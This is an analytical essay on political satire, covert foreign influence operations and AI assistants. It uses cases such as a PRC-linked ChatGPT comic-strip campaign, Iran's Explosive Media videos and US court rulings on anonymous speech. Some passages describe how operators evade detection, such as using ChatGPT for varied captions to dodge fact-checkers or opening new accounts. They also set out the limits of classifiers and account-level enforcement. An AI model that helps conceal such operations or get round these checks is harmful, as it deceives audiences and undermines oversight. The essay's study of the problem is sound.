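# Political satire, covert state propaganda and AI assistants

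## The request, the assistant and the terms

Political satire criticises people and institutions by making fun of them, and people now ask AI assistants to help with it. An assistant is a general-purpose AI model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text or makes images on request. Governments also use these tools, sometimes through hired firms, to produce political material for audiences who do not know a government is behind it. A citizen and a foreign ministry's contractor may both ask for a cartoon that mocks a president's tariffs. The company that runs the assistant must decide how the assistant responds to such requests, usually without knowing who is asking.

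### One request, two senders

Suppose an assistant receives this request: "Draw a four-panel comic strip showing how data centres push up household electricity bills." Data centres are buildings full of computers that run AI models and other online services, and they use a lot of power.

The request could come from a campaigner in an Ohio town where a developer wants to build a data centre. The campaigner's electricity bill has gone up, the council votes next month, and a comic strip will get more attention in the town's Facebook group than a page of electricity rates. The request could also come from someone abroad who works for a private company whose client is a government. That government wants Americans to oppose data centres because its own AI industry competes with theirs. The contractor will post the strip from an account with an invented name, someone else's photograph and a false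 home town in Ohio.

The campaigner and the contractor can type exactly the same sentence, because the campaigner has no reason to mention the council vote and the contractor has every reason not to mention the client. A careless contractor may leave clues, but the job doesn't require any. This resembles a real case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users asked for comic strips on the same theme. "The debate existed already," OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

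The government in the example could be any government. The reader's own government may run the same kind of campaign aimed at voters in another country, and a sound answer has to apply in that case too.

The strip is not plainly false, so the assistant cannot just object to the claim and leave the sender out of it. The Regulatory Assistance Project, an energy policy organisation, sees strong evidence that data centres already raise household costs in one American region, made up of the states, including Ohio, that buy their power through the competitive market of the grid operator PJM. The consultancy E3 attributed about half of a recent jump in PJM's capacity prices (what power plants receive for promising to be available) to growing demand, and the rest to plant retirements, changed market rules and other supply-side causes. E3 found no evidence that households had subsidised data centres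 in the past. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) looked for large local increases in bills and found none. One of its estimates was an increase of about 35 cents a month and another was a decrease of two dollars, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

These findings may well be compatible, since a price rise that spreads across a whole market would hardly show up as a difference between postcodes. A strip that blames data centres for higher bills in Ohio simplifies, as cartoons do, but it has some basis. Neither sender is lying merely by asking for it.

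### Satire, dissent, propaganda and covert operations

Five terms need fixing, because people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

- Satire is work that criticises people or institutions through ridicule, exaggeration or irony. Example: a last panel in which a family eats by candlelight next to a data centre with every window lit.
- Dissent is public opposition to those in power or to a prevailing policy. Example: a resident speaks against the data centre at a council meeting.
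- Propaganda is communication designed to move opinion in favour of a state, party or cause, whether true or false, open or hidden. Example: an energy ministry puts up posters, under its own logo, in praise of its new power stations.
- A covert influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Example: a ministry pays a firm to praise the power stations in the voices of people who do not exist.
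- Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misleading others about who runs them. Example: one office runs thirty accounts that pose as strangers and applaud each other's posts.

By these definitions, the campaigner's strip is satire, dissent and also propaganda, since the campaigner made it to win people over to a cause. Calling it propaganda doesn't accuse the campaigner of lying or secrecy. The fourth term is the one that implies secrecy. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) also emphasizes concealment, in attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions" of the people responsible.

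Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower idea that comes from the social media companies. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy that covers Facebook and Instagram, applies the term only when false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. Meta applies the rule regardless of the posts' content or ideology. A covert influence operation can lack both features. For example, a ministry might quietly pay a real cartoonist who posts under a real name and never mentions the money. Fake accounts can also serve purposes unrelated to any state, such as selling face cream.

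Meta defines foreign interference as coordinated inauthentic behaviour whose operators are not in the same country as the audience they target. If the contractor moved to Ohio and kept the same client, the accounts would still break the rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour but would no longer count as foreign interference. Neither definition covers a foreigner who criticises American data centres openly, under a real name. An earlier version of the policy also had a category for operations attributable to a government, but the current one does not.

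Hiding one's name does not by itself make an operation covert. The campaigner might work for the local power company and post under a pen name to keep the job. A rule that treated concealment as proof of bad faith would catch the campaigner first and probably miss the contractor, because the contractor's invented Ohio resident has a full name and a photograph.

### Actor, behaviour and content

The standard framework investigators use to analyse such campaigns comes from *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) by Camille François, who was then at Graphika, a company that studies social networks, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It separates three things that can make an online campaign deceptive. The actor is whoever runs the campaign, and a manipulative actor runs it knowingly while hiding identity and intent. Behaviour covers the techniques that let a few people pass for many, such as automated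 accounts, paid engagement and troll farms. Content is the post itself, which can do harm whoever sends it, for example by recommending a false cure for cancer.

According to François, the American public worried about actors, technology companies policed behaviour, and governments tried to regulate content. François thought regulators exaggerated the role of content because every user can see and judge a post, while an outsider can rarely tell who is behind it or see a pattern form across many accounts. The emphasis on content has a drawback, because human rights law protects much of the speech that governments call harmful. François also defended anonymity and pseudonyms, because they shelter vulnerable people and abolishing them would do little to stop a well-funded intelligence service.

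Others have adopted and extended the scheme. In Brookings' *Adding a ‘D’ to the ABC disinformation framework*, Alexandre Alaphilippe of the research group EU DisinfoLab proposed a fourth element, distribution, which covers how a platform's design, algorithms and advertising carry a post to readers. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* kept François's three elements and added degree and effect, roughly how far a campaign reaches and what it changes.

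An assistant asked to make the comic strip can fill in little of this scheme. It can see the content, which is the sort of thing that people in Ohio post of their own accord, but it doesn't know who the actor is. When the request arrives, no account has posted or applauded the strip, so there is no behaviour to assess yet, and the strip has had neither reach nor effect. François was writing about social media platforms, whose staff can examine existing posts and the accounts that carry them, whereas an assistant gets the request before anything is posted. *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), OpenAI's case study of the Chinese accounts, does sort its findings under the headings "Actor" and "Behavior", but OpenAI's investigators wrote it after the posts had appeared.

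So the assistant can judge only one element from the request alone, and that element doesn't distinguish the two senders. Output like this, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, is usually called dual-use content.

### Where a company can act

A company can intervene at three points: how it trains the model to respond, the rules it sets for customers, and what it does about accounts. How much anyone can see from each point varies a good deal.

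The company first decides how the model should respond to various kinds of request, publishes these principles in a behaviour specification, and trains the model to follow them. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. Neither document guarantees how the model will reply in a particular case. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and cannot cover every situation.

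The trained model has to respond to the comic strip request almost immediately, using only the message, the conversation so far, and any instructions from the business whose product it is running in. OpenAI writes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also says that Claude typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves or their intentions. The constitution still gives stated reasons some weight, since they can make an innocent reading more or less likely, and a person who lies to get help takes on part of the blame for what follows.

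Memory can tell an assistant a little more about who is asking. The October Model Spec has a section on how models should handle memories and earlier conversations, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported. An assistant with memory might have a record that this user spent the spring asking about zoning law, which would be evidence that the user is the campaigner. But the record covers only one user, and a contractor can open a new account.

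The usage policy sets out the company's rules on what customers may do with its models. It addresses people, while the behaviour specification describes the model, and it can forbid a purpose that never shows in a request, such as posting the strip under a false identity. But somebody or something has to apply the rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the automated part of that work. Classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or trained for the purpose, check live conversations for particular kinds of violation. When a classifier flags something, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. This helps when the text reveals the sender's identity or purpose. With the comic strip, a classifier that reads only the conversation has no more information about the sender than the model does.

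Account-level enforcement means investigating and banning users for their pattern of activity rather than refusing a single request. Sanctions under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* range from a warning to throttled or limited access, suspension and termination. Staff can see much more at this level than in a single request because they can compare many accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, since some misuse, including automated influence operations, may look like a violation only in aggregate. Its investigators also compare their own records with outside reporting and monitor social media. If thirty accounts request comic strips in the same week, and the strips then appear on X under thirty invented names, an investigator can see behaviour that wasn't visible in the individual requests, and perhaps has a lead on the actor. Investigators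 can then make an attribution, which is a judgement, held with more or less confidence, about who is behind an activity.

Even this view has gaps. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. By the time an investigator has identified the operation, the strips are already online, and closing a ChatGPT account does not remove them from X. This view also depends on the company running the model on its own computers. When someone downloads an open-weight model, which is published for anyone to run, the developer has no account to ban.

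Part of the problem is therefore how much the model should leave to the later stages. Askell and colleagues write that Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude have their own safeguards. But the model has to respond before the investigators have finished. The campaigner and the contractor send it the same words, so if it draws the strip for one, it will also draw it for the other.

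An assistant receives a request for lawful political satire. An honest citizen or a covert state operation could have sent it in the same words, and nothing in the conversation shows which did. What single way of responding should the company choose for everyone who sends this request, given what its usage policy and account-level enforcement can catch afterwards?

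## Satire that is also propaganda

For almost seventy years, the Soviet authorities published a satirical magazine called *Krokodil* ("Crocodile"). It began in 1922 as a supplement to a workers' newspaper, and the publishing house of *Pravda*, the Communist Party's daily, later printed it in millions of copies. Its cartoonists mocked idle managers, drunken workmen and shoddy goods, and in the foreign pages they drew American generals and bankers profiting from war. They left the top leaders and the one-party system alone, so their cartoons directed readers' anger at mid-level bureaucrats and foreigners.

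*Krokodil* was both satire and propaganda. Propaganda is defined by its purpose, so it can take many forms, including satire. A hymn or a table of steel output can be propaganda without a joke in it, and a satirist may only want to make a pompous mayor look silly.

Satire is poorly defined as work that mocks the powerful from below and is not made for a state. State employment does limit whom an artist can mock, and a *Krokodil* artist who drew Stalin as a fool would have faced far worse than dismissal. But if a student in Chicago and an embassy's press officer produced identical drawings of Donald Trump, this definition would count only the student's as satire, and nobody could tell which it was by looking. Power is also relative. An Iranian animator who mocks Trump while American aircraft attack Tehran is mocking someone far more powerful, and may also be serving Iran's rulers.

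### Five properties in one phrase

"State propaganda" is usually an accusation, but people who use the phrase may mean different offences. It conflates at least five properties.

- State sponsorship: a government pays for the work, commissions it or directs it.
- Foreign origin: the people behind the work are in a different country from its intended audience.
- Concealed source: the audience cannot find out who made the work or paid for it, or gets a false answer.
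- Coordination: several accounts or outlets push the work according to a common plan.
- Falsity: the work leads its audience to believe something untrue. Exaggeration that everybody recognises doesn't count, because nobody who sees Trump as a yellow-headed toy comes away misinformed about his head.

The table compares six cases on these properties. Explosive Media is an Iranian studio whose Lego-style cartoons mocked Trump during the 2026 war. The White House and Iranian embassies also posted memes about that war. The US government paid for *Parazit*, a satirical television programme in Persian. The last row is the Ohio campaigner's comic strip about electricity bills, posted under a pen name.

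| Case | State sponsor | Foreign to its audience | Source concealed | Coordinated | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive Media's videos | In part: officials commissioned some projects | Yes | In part: anonymous makers, who at first denied working for the state | State accounts shared them; no common plan shown | Several |
| White House war memes | Yes | No | No | Openly, if at all | Few factual claims |
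| Iranian embassy's post of Jesus punching Trump | Yes | Yes | No | Openly | No |
| *Krokodil* in the Soviet Union | Yes | No | No | Openly | Some |
| *Parazit* | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not the usual complaint |
| Campaigner's strip | No | No | Yes | No | It simplifies |

The honest citizen is the only case with a plain "yes" under concealment. Four of the five state-linked cases carry the name of a government or state publisher, and the fifth, Explosive Media, is harder to classify.

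### Explosive Media

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 March a small Tehran group, Explosive Media, switched from Persian videos with human presenters, which few people had watched, to English cartoons with AI-generated figures in the style of Lego toys, according to RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*. RRM Canada is the Canadian government's Rapid Response Mechanism, which looks into foreign information operations. According to *Inside the Lego World of Explosive Media*, the group's founder said the team had fewer than ten members, none older than 25.

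The videos, which set rap lyrics to fast animation, are recognisably satire. In one, Trump falls through a whirl of papers from the Epstein files, the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The National (2026) described another in which Trump has a nightmare about the results of bombing Iran's civilian infrastructure and ends up crying as he eats a taco, a reference to the taunt "Trump Always Chickens Out". Trump had also threatened to take Iran back to the Stone Age. The Standard reported that, after the April ceasefire, the group released a video in which Iranian generals press a red button labelled "Back to the Stone Age" and devastate the region themselves.

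RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million people saw one of the videos in March, and that the true number was probably 200 million. The lower figure is uncertain because RRM Canada describes it as a count of users in one place and a count of views in another, and one person can view a video many times. The audience was very large either way. Russian and Iranian state-controlled accounts promoted the first video within twelve hours, but RRM Canada traced less than 5 per cent of the month's views to accounts located in Russia or Iran. The British channel GB News shared one of the videos with a caption crediting Iranian state television, but according to IranWire, official state broadcasters did not make the videos. As McNeil (2026) acknowledged in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, it is unclear whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

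The group had called itself "totally independent". A BBC podcast then interviewed its representative, who sat in silhouette and asked to be called Mr Explosive. He first denied working for the Iranian government, but admitted under further questioning that it was a "customer". He had already told the BBC in Instagram messages that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. The BBC's account, reprinted by Kaur in *We Spoke To The Man Making Viral Lego-Style AI Videos For Iran*, doesn't identify those videos. Having a government customer doesn't make a studio a government department, but it does mean the studio isn't totally independent.

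Outsiders suspect closer ties, partly because the group was online when Iran had cut off the internet for almost everyone in the country. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told McNeil that anyone with the bandwidth to make and upload such videos was "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". Mr Explosive said he reached the BBC through "journalist internet" that the government had granted. This shows that he was online with the state's permission, which the state could have withdrawn, but it doesn't show who wrote the jokes.

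RRM Canada has more specific evidence. It identified the presenter of more than twenty of the group's Persian videos as a former member of Saeed Jalili's social media team. Jalili ran for president in 2024 and represents the Supreme Leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Subscribers to one of Jalili's accounts were later told to follow the presenter at Explosive Media. RRM Canada concludes that the group is "likely linked" to Jalili, but in the summary it makes the stronger claim that it has "directly linked" the operation to the state.

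RRM Canada dates the recommendation to June 2025, the month it says the group launched, but the endnotes in Global Affairs Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026), the printable version of the same study, cite posts from December 2024 and January 2025. The launch date may be wrong, since the BBC traces the first videos to early 2025. Even if the dates are reconciled, the link depends on one man, whom RRM Canada matched partly by his appearance. I think this evidence supports "likely linked" but not "directly linked."

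*Inside the Lego World of Explosive Media* draws on 2,840 messages from the group's own Telegram channel, dated 31 December to 9 April, with a two-week gap in January. Before the war the channel carried some mild criticism of the government, such as mockery of an economic adviser's appointment. By mid-March the group was making music videos in praise of the Revolutionary Guards. New state money could explain the change, but so could fear, or the ordinary anger of people in their twenties whose city was under attack. The posts can't show which explanation is right, because they would look the same in each case.

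### Errors, removals and threats

The videos misinformed people even though they were cartoons. One showed Iranian forces capturing the pilot of a downed American jet. US officials say special forces rescued the airman on 4 April, but Mr Explosive suggested to the BBC that there had been no lost pilot and the Americans had come to steal uranium. Other clips showed power stations, airports and industrial sites in the Gulf in ruins when most had suffered limited damage. An American TikTok influencer treated the Lego videos as news, telling viewers that they had been "shockingly accurate so far" and had been the first to report the uranium story.

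Unlike a caricature's exaggeration, this falsehood could mislead viewers. They know that Trump does not have a flaming backside, but few could know what had happened on a mountainside in Iran. The BBC also asked about a scene in which Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drinks blood, which recalls a centuries-old slander against Jews. Mr Explosive replied that the videos were anti-Zionist. The objection to that scene involves none of the five properties, and it would apply equally to an American cartoonist with no sponsor.

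YouTube suspended the group's channel on 27 March and confirmed its termination in mid-April. Combs (2026), in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*, quoted the group's complaint that YouTube had acted over "violent content". But YouTube said the channel had breached its policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams, and did not elaborate, according to AFP's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026). Matters covered by those policies include misleading thumbnails, comment spam and unauthorised use of other people's material. The public therefore can't tell whether YouTube objected to the group's sponsor, to some deception about its identity or to something as mundane as links. Other creators kept sharing the videos on YouTube, and Iran's foreign ministry criticised the ban, as RTÉ reported.

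Google, which owns YouTube, has a separate category for coordinated influence operations. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists removals of channels linked to Iran, Russia and China, but also 157 channels linked to the United States that promoted one American party against another, 31 linked to the United Kingdom that supported Iran, and 45 linked to Denmark that supported the European Union. All of these campaigns were coordinated, but many dealt with domestic politics, and "linked to" a country doesn't mean that its government was responsible. The bulletin doesn't name individual channels and covers a period that began after YouTube suspended Explosive Media, so it doesn't show why YouTube did so.

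When Senator Lindsey Graham died in July, the group released a video in which a cloaked figure frightens Graham into a fatal heart attack. A medic then ticks "Lindsey" off a list on which "Laura" comes next. The activist Laura Loomer took it as a death threat. *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports the group's claim that X removed the video after 1.9 million views and locked the group's account. The newspaper links the group to the Revolutionary Guards, but offers no evidence of its own beyond Loomer's accusation and the "customer" remark. A platform would have good reason to remove the threat even if no state had sponsored it.

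The same month, NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) relayed a New York Post story that the author of viral pro-Iranian Lego videos was a nurse living in the United States. If the story refers to Explosive Media's videos, it is hard to reconcile with the Canadian findings. But RRM Canada also found a growing number of imitators, and the nurse may well be one of them, or a collaborator. If the nurse works alone, the videos closely resemble Tehran's in form and message but have no foreign origin and no state behind them.

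The group still claims independence. On 30 November one of its members told China's state broadcaster CGTN that the Iranian government does not run it, according to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026). The member said the group earns money from music sales and licensing, and claimed that someone in the US military donates part of a monthly salary. Two days later Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) celebrated the studio's international recognition. Praise from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, shows that the state likes the videos but does not show who runs the studio.

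Explosive Media therefore concealed only its members' names and, for a time, its customer. It never hid that it was Iranian or whose side it was on. This is much less deceptive than the contractor's invention of an Ohio resident. Whether hiding who paid is enough to wrong the audience depends on what makes concealment wrong.

### Memes with a government's name on them

The White House was making war memes before Explosive Media's first Lego video. 404 Media reported that on 5 March the White House's X account posted a video mixing footage of the war with Superman, Iron Man's Tony Stark and Walter White from *Breaking Bad*. Another video combined military images with the video game *Call of Duty*. McNeil reported that these memes were for an American audience, and an analyst told RTÉ that they looked like a continuation of a domestic political campaign.

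Only some of this is satire, and much of it is closer to boasting with borrowed heroes. But it is government propaganda, published under an official name and aimed at the voters who can remove that government. Someone who objects to state sponsorship itself should object to this at least as much as to Iran's cartoons, since Americans' own taxes pay for it. Most of the criticism was instead that the videos make light of killing, an objection that none of the five properties captures. Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) quoted an American army veteran who disliked seeing war reduced to "some sort of a gaming strategy type of event". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to pick that quotation, but the veteran had said it on American public television.

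Openly official posts can also be false. On 30 August Trump posted what appeared to be an AI-generated video of explosions on Kharg Island, with a caption saying the island was "being blown to smithereens". Iranian sources gave no sign of an attack there, according to a Newsweek report shared in *Trump Posts AI Video of Kharg Island Being Destroyed* (reinheitsgebot, 2026). I think a video like this is more likely to mislead than the Lego pilot, because it has no joke to put viewers on guard and comes from the person who would have ordered the strike.

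In April the Iranian embassy in Tajikistan responded to an AI image that portrayed Trump as a Jesus-like figure by posting one in which Jesus punches Trump into hell. Pursuit's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* reported that the post drew more than 17 million views within a day. The post was state-sponsored and foreign, and probably part of a wider plan, since NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran’s Plastic Propaganda Coup* describes Iranian embassies' posts as coordinated. But the embassy posted it under its own name, and it contained no claim that a viewer could mistake for fact. I don't think it deceived anyone, though a Christian may find it blasphemous and a diplomat may find it undignified.

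### *Krokodil* and *Parazit*

*Krokodil* is the clearest evidence that open, domestic satire can do terrible harm. In January 1953 it joined the press campaign against a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, whom the Soviet police had accused of plotting to murder the country's leaders. The police had invented the plot, as the government admitted that April, after Stalin's death. Every reader knew who published the magazine. The cartoons were objectionable because they were false and hateful, and because no rival magazine could print a reply. Monopoly is also missing from the list of five, but it matters because state sponsorship is much less worrying where readers can buy other publications.

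Two Iranian emigrants, Kambiz Hosseini and Saman Arbabi, presented the satirical show *Parazit* from Washington between 2009 and 2012 on the Persian service of Voice of America, which the US government funds. The title means static, the noise that viewers in Iran got when their government jammed satellite channels. Each week the presenters mocked Iran's leaders in a style that drew comparisons with America's *The Daily Show*, and Iranians watched by satellite and over the internet.

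*Parazit* was at least as foreign and state-sponsored as Explosive Media. A state paid for both, and both sent jokes across a border to turn an audience against its own government. Someone who admires *Parazit* and condemns the Lego videos needs to point to some other difference. One possible difference is openness. *Parazit* went out under Voice of America's name, while Explosive Media denied that the Iranian state was a customer until the BBC pressed it. Another is editorial control. American law bars officials from interfering in Voice of America's journalism, and no comparable protection is known to cover Explosive Media, which depends on the Iranian state for its internet connection. The Lego videos' treatment of the pilot and the ruined Gulf airports also counts against them on accuracy.

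A defender of *Parazit* might instead argue that its cause was good. Iran's government jails its critics, and an exile's programme could say what people inside the country could not. That is a serious reason to value *Parazit*, but it concerns the merits of the two governments and would apply equally to a programme with no state money. An Iranian who regards the United States as the aggressor will make the same argument on Iran's behalf. A rule that treats every state alike has to be based on differences such as openness, editorial control and accuracy.

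### Obvious fakes and hidden ones

Most political AI content has nothing to do with foreign governments. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) examines its use around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, drawing on 64 hours of interviews with 72 people. The 35 in Taiwan were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials. The 37 in India included both defenders and people who make content for a living, such as political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

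The researchers sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or attacks its subject. They call a flattering portrayal with obvious AI a "soft fake", such as one that superimposes India's prime minister on a dancing rapper. A flattering portrayal that hides the AI is an "auth fake", which the politician has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into other languages. A hostile portrayal with obvious AI is a "deep roast", such as one that puts two opposition leaders' faces on Bollywood actors who bemoan their failures. They reserve "deepfake" for hostile portrayals that hide the AI.

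Defenders in both places had mainly expected deepfakes, but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made the AI obvious on purpose. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making a candidate's image more cartoonish so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and said that people who understood the story "do not care whether the image is real". Creators also feared defamation charges and losing a reputation that brought them clients. One AI company founder began adding visible watermarks after a scandal over a deepfake of an actress. Daepp and colleagues conclude that these creators mainly wanted to persuade, and that any deception was only a means to that.

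Under this scheme, Explosive Media's videos and a teenager's parody of a mayor are both deep roasts. Neither axis covers who paid for a video. Netanyahu's wartime video to Iranians, which used AI to make him seem to speak Persian, looks like an auth fake, although everyone knew which government it came from. Whether a video is obviously AI-made is separate from whether its sponsor is obvious, so labeling it as AI doesn't reveal who sponsored it.

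The study also found deception that doesn't rely on false images. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT wrote more varied captions than a hired writer would, which helped when promoting a hashtag because fact-checkers who noticed repetition would call the posts sponsored. Taiwan's defenders worried more about the volume of posts crowding out other discussion than about any particular lie. In both cases, every post could be accurate, but coordination and concealment mislead people into thinking that many independent citizens are speaking.

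Interviews can show that such practices exist and what reasons people give for them, but not how common the practices or reasons are. Daepp and colleagues found participants through experts, existing contacts and referrals, and most were experts or elites, so the study can't show whether audiences were persuaded or fooled. They interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so the finding about creators' motives comes from India, and the account of operators' aims in Taiwan comes from the operators' opponents. One researcher coded all the interviews. A consultant who fears prosecution also has an obvious motive to tell a visiting researcher that deception is bad for business. I would therefore trust the influencer's remark about dodging fact-checkers, which did the speaker no credit, more than the assurances of good conduct.

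## What is wrong with covert foreign influence

Most people would say that the contractor who posts a comic strip under the name of an invented Ohio resident does something wrong, even if the strip is fair, but it is harder to say why. The contractor may be hiding information that readers need, secretly taking part in other people's self-government, or making a view look more popular than it is.

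Two imaginary cases can test these answers. Suppose the mayor of Dayton, Ohio, signed a contract for a data centre without reading it, and later admitted this. In the first case, a foreign government's agent draws the mayor signing in a blindfold and posts the cartoon as "Dana Miller", a Dayton nurse who does not exist. In the second, a real Dayton nurse who has never seen the agent's post draws and posts the same cartoon. In both cases, the cartoon is funny and its claim is true.

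Several American court rulings on the First Amendment are relevant to these cases. The amendment limits what the government may do to speech, so the rulings don't determine what a private company's assistant may refuse to draw. Judges can also protect speech without approving of it. But their reasons are useful because they had to deal with real leaflets, magazines and films.

### Hidden sources

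The argument about hidden sources has three premises:

1. Readers reasonably judge a message partly by who is behind it, because a source's interests affect what the message includes and leaves out.
2. A false name takes this information away and puts something untrue in its place.
3. It is wrong to persuade people by depriving them of information they need to judge a message.

The agent therefore wrongs Dana Miller's readers even though the cartoon is true. An essay on the website Innovation Toronto supports the first premise with the example of an anonymous note that accuses a friend of betrayal. The recipient can't tell whether the note is a warning, a slander or a cruel joke without knowing who wrote it.

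But honest people hide their names too. In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some had her name on them, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of the person responsible for it, and its elections commission fined her $100. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her 7–2 in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

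Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, thought that an unknown citizen's name told readers little. He added that a writer may leave it off for fear of retaliation, or to keep readers who dislike the writer from prejudging the message. The agent could give the second reason too, since many Americans who would laugh at a nurse's cartoon would dismiss the same drawing from a foreign ministry.

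Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, cited a dispute in New Jersey. In 1779 a satirist who signed as "Cincinnatus" attacked the governor, William Livingston, and the upper house of the legislature tried to make the printer reveal the author. The printer refused. By 1784 Livingston was attacking the legislature under the name "Scipio" and defending the right to publish anonymously.

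The best reply is that leaving a name off is different from giving a false one. Readers of an unsigned leaflet "can see it is anonymous," as a New York judge quoted by Stevens put it, and can trust it less if they want to. Dana Miller's readers can't make that adjustment, because they think they know who she is. Ohio had separate rules against falsely identifying a source, which Stevens expressly declined to judge.

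The New York case behind that remark is an awkward example. According to Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *McIntyre*, it involved letters that Republicans had sent in the name of an "Action Committee for the Liberal Party". Readers could not see that these letters were anonymous. Scalia also argued that people lie less when they have to sign, and pointed out that nearly every American state, along with Australia, Canada and England, restricted anonymous campaigning. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the majority but thought a state might still require disclosure "in other, larger circumstances", which could well include a government-funded campaign.

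The third premise therefore needs narrowing: it is wrong to give readers a false answer about something that could reasonably change their judgment. Pen names such as "Publius", which Hamilton, Madison and Jay used for the Federalist Papers, pass this test because nobody thinks an ancient Roman wrote the essays. "Dana Miller, nurse" fails it, as would a nurse invented by a data centre developer to praise the project, so this argument isn't specifically about foreigners.

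### Outsiders who pose as members

Much of the scholarship on Russia's interference in the 2016 American election starts instead from the idea that a country's politics belong to its members. According to *Influence War and Ethics* (2024), some scholars see foreign influence campaigns as an infringement of sovereignty, and others argue that they undermine a people's right to self-determination. The sovereignty objection is hard to apply to a cartoon, because international law is usually understood to prohibit intervention only when it is coercive, and a cartoon doesn't force anyone to do anything. In *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, the legal scholar Jens Ohlin therefore based the complaint on self-determination.

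Ohlin's later chapter *Election Interference* bases the wrong on rules of membership. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A people governs itself when its own members make its political decisions.
2. Outsiders may tell the members what they think, but only members may take part as members.
3. An outsider who secretly poses as a member takes part as one.

If so, the agent impairs Dayton's self-government by posing as Dana Miller, however good the cartoon is.

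An obvious objection is that nobody has lost any power to decide. Only residents vote, and each of them can laugh at the cartoon or scroll past it. They may even vote better because they saw it.

The law gives this objection some support. A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that the Treasury classed as "communist political propaganda". Officials destroyed it unless the addressee returned a card within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review*. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down without dissent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). It ruled on the narrow ground that people should not have to ask the government in writing for their mail, especially since teachers and officials might be afraid to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*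 calls this the first ruling to establish that listeners have First Amendment rights independent of any speaker's.

The government had also complained that the countries sending the propaganda kept American publications out. Justice William Brennan replied that this could never justify the United States doing the same. If Americans may read Beijing's magazine, a foreign government can't violate their self-government merely by trying to persuade them.

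Ohlin's argument is still compatible with *Lamont*, though, because Ohlin accepts that outsiders may speak and objects only to their hiding who they are. The *Peking Review* arrived under its own name, and Lamont knew what it was. The ruling protected a reader's right to receive the magazine. Brennan left open whether a foreign government has any right of its own to send it, and nobody in the case claimed a right to send it under a false name.

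*Meese v. Keene* shows how a law can require openness without banning anything. The Foreign Agents Registration Act made agents of foreign governments label the political material they distributed, which it called "political propaganda". Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian government films about nuclear war and acid rain, one of them an Oscar winner. He feared the term would ruin his reputation, and cited a poll in which 49.1 per cent of respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown such films.

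In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that Congress could keep the term "propaganda". Stevens, again writing for the majority, noted that the Act's definition covered completely accurate material and applied to friendly governments as well as hostile ones. The majority held that disclosure helped the public evaluate the films. Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that most people hear "propaganda" as an accusation, whatever the statute means by it, and that fear of the accusation deters people from showing the films. Given the poll, Blackmun has the stronger argument on this point, but he is objecting more to a loaded word than to telling viewers that Canada made the films.

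The case also resembles that of the two Dayton cartoons. The Canadian film board's New York office had to label the films because it was a foreign agent. The Justice Department said it would not make Keene attach the notice if he showed the same films. Blackmun thought this defeated the notice's purpose, because audiences might never see it. But treating the office and Keene differently makes sense if the duty comes from acting for a foreign government rather than from the film's content.

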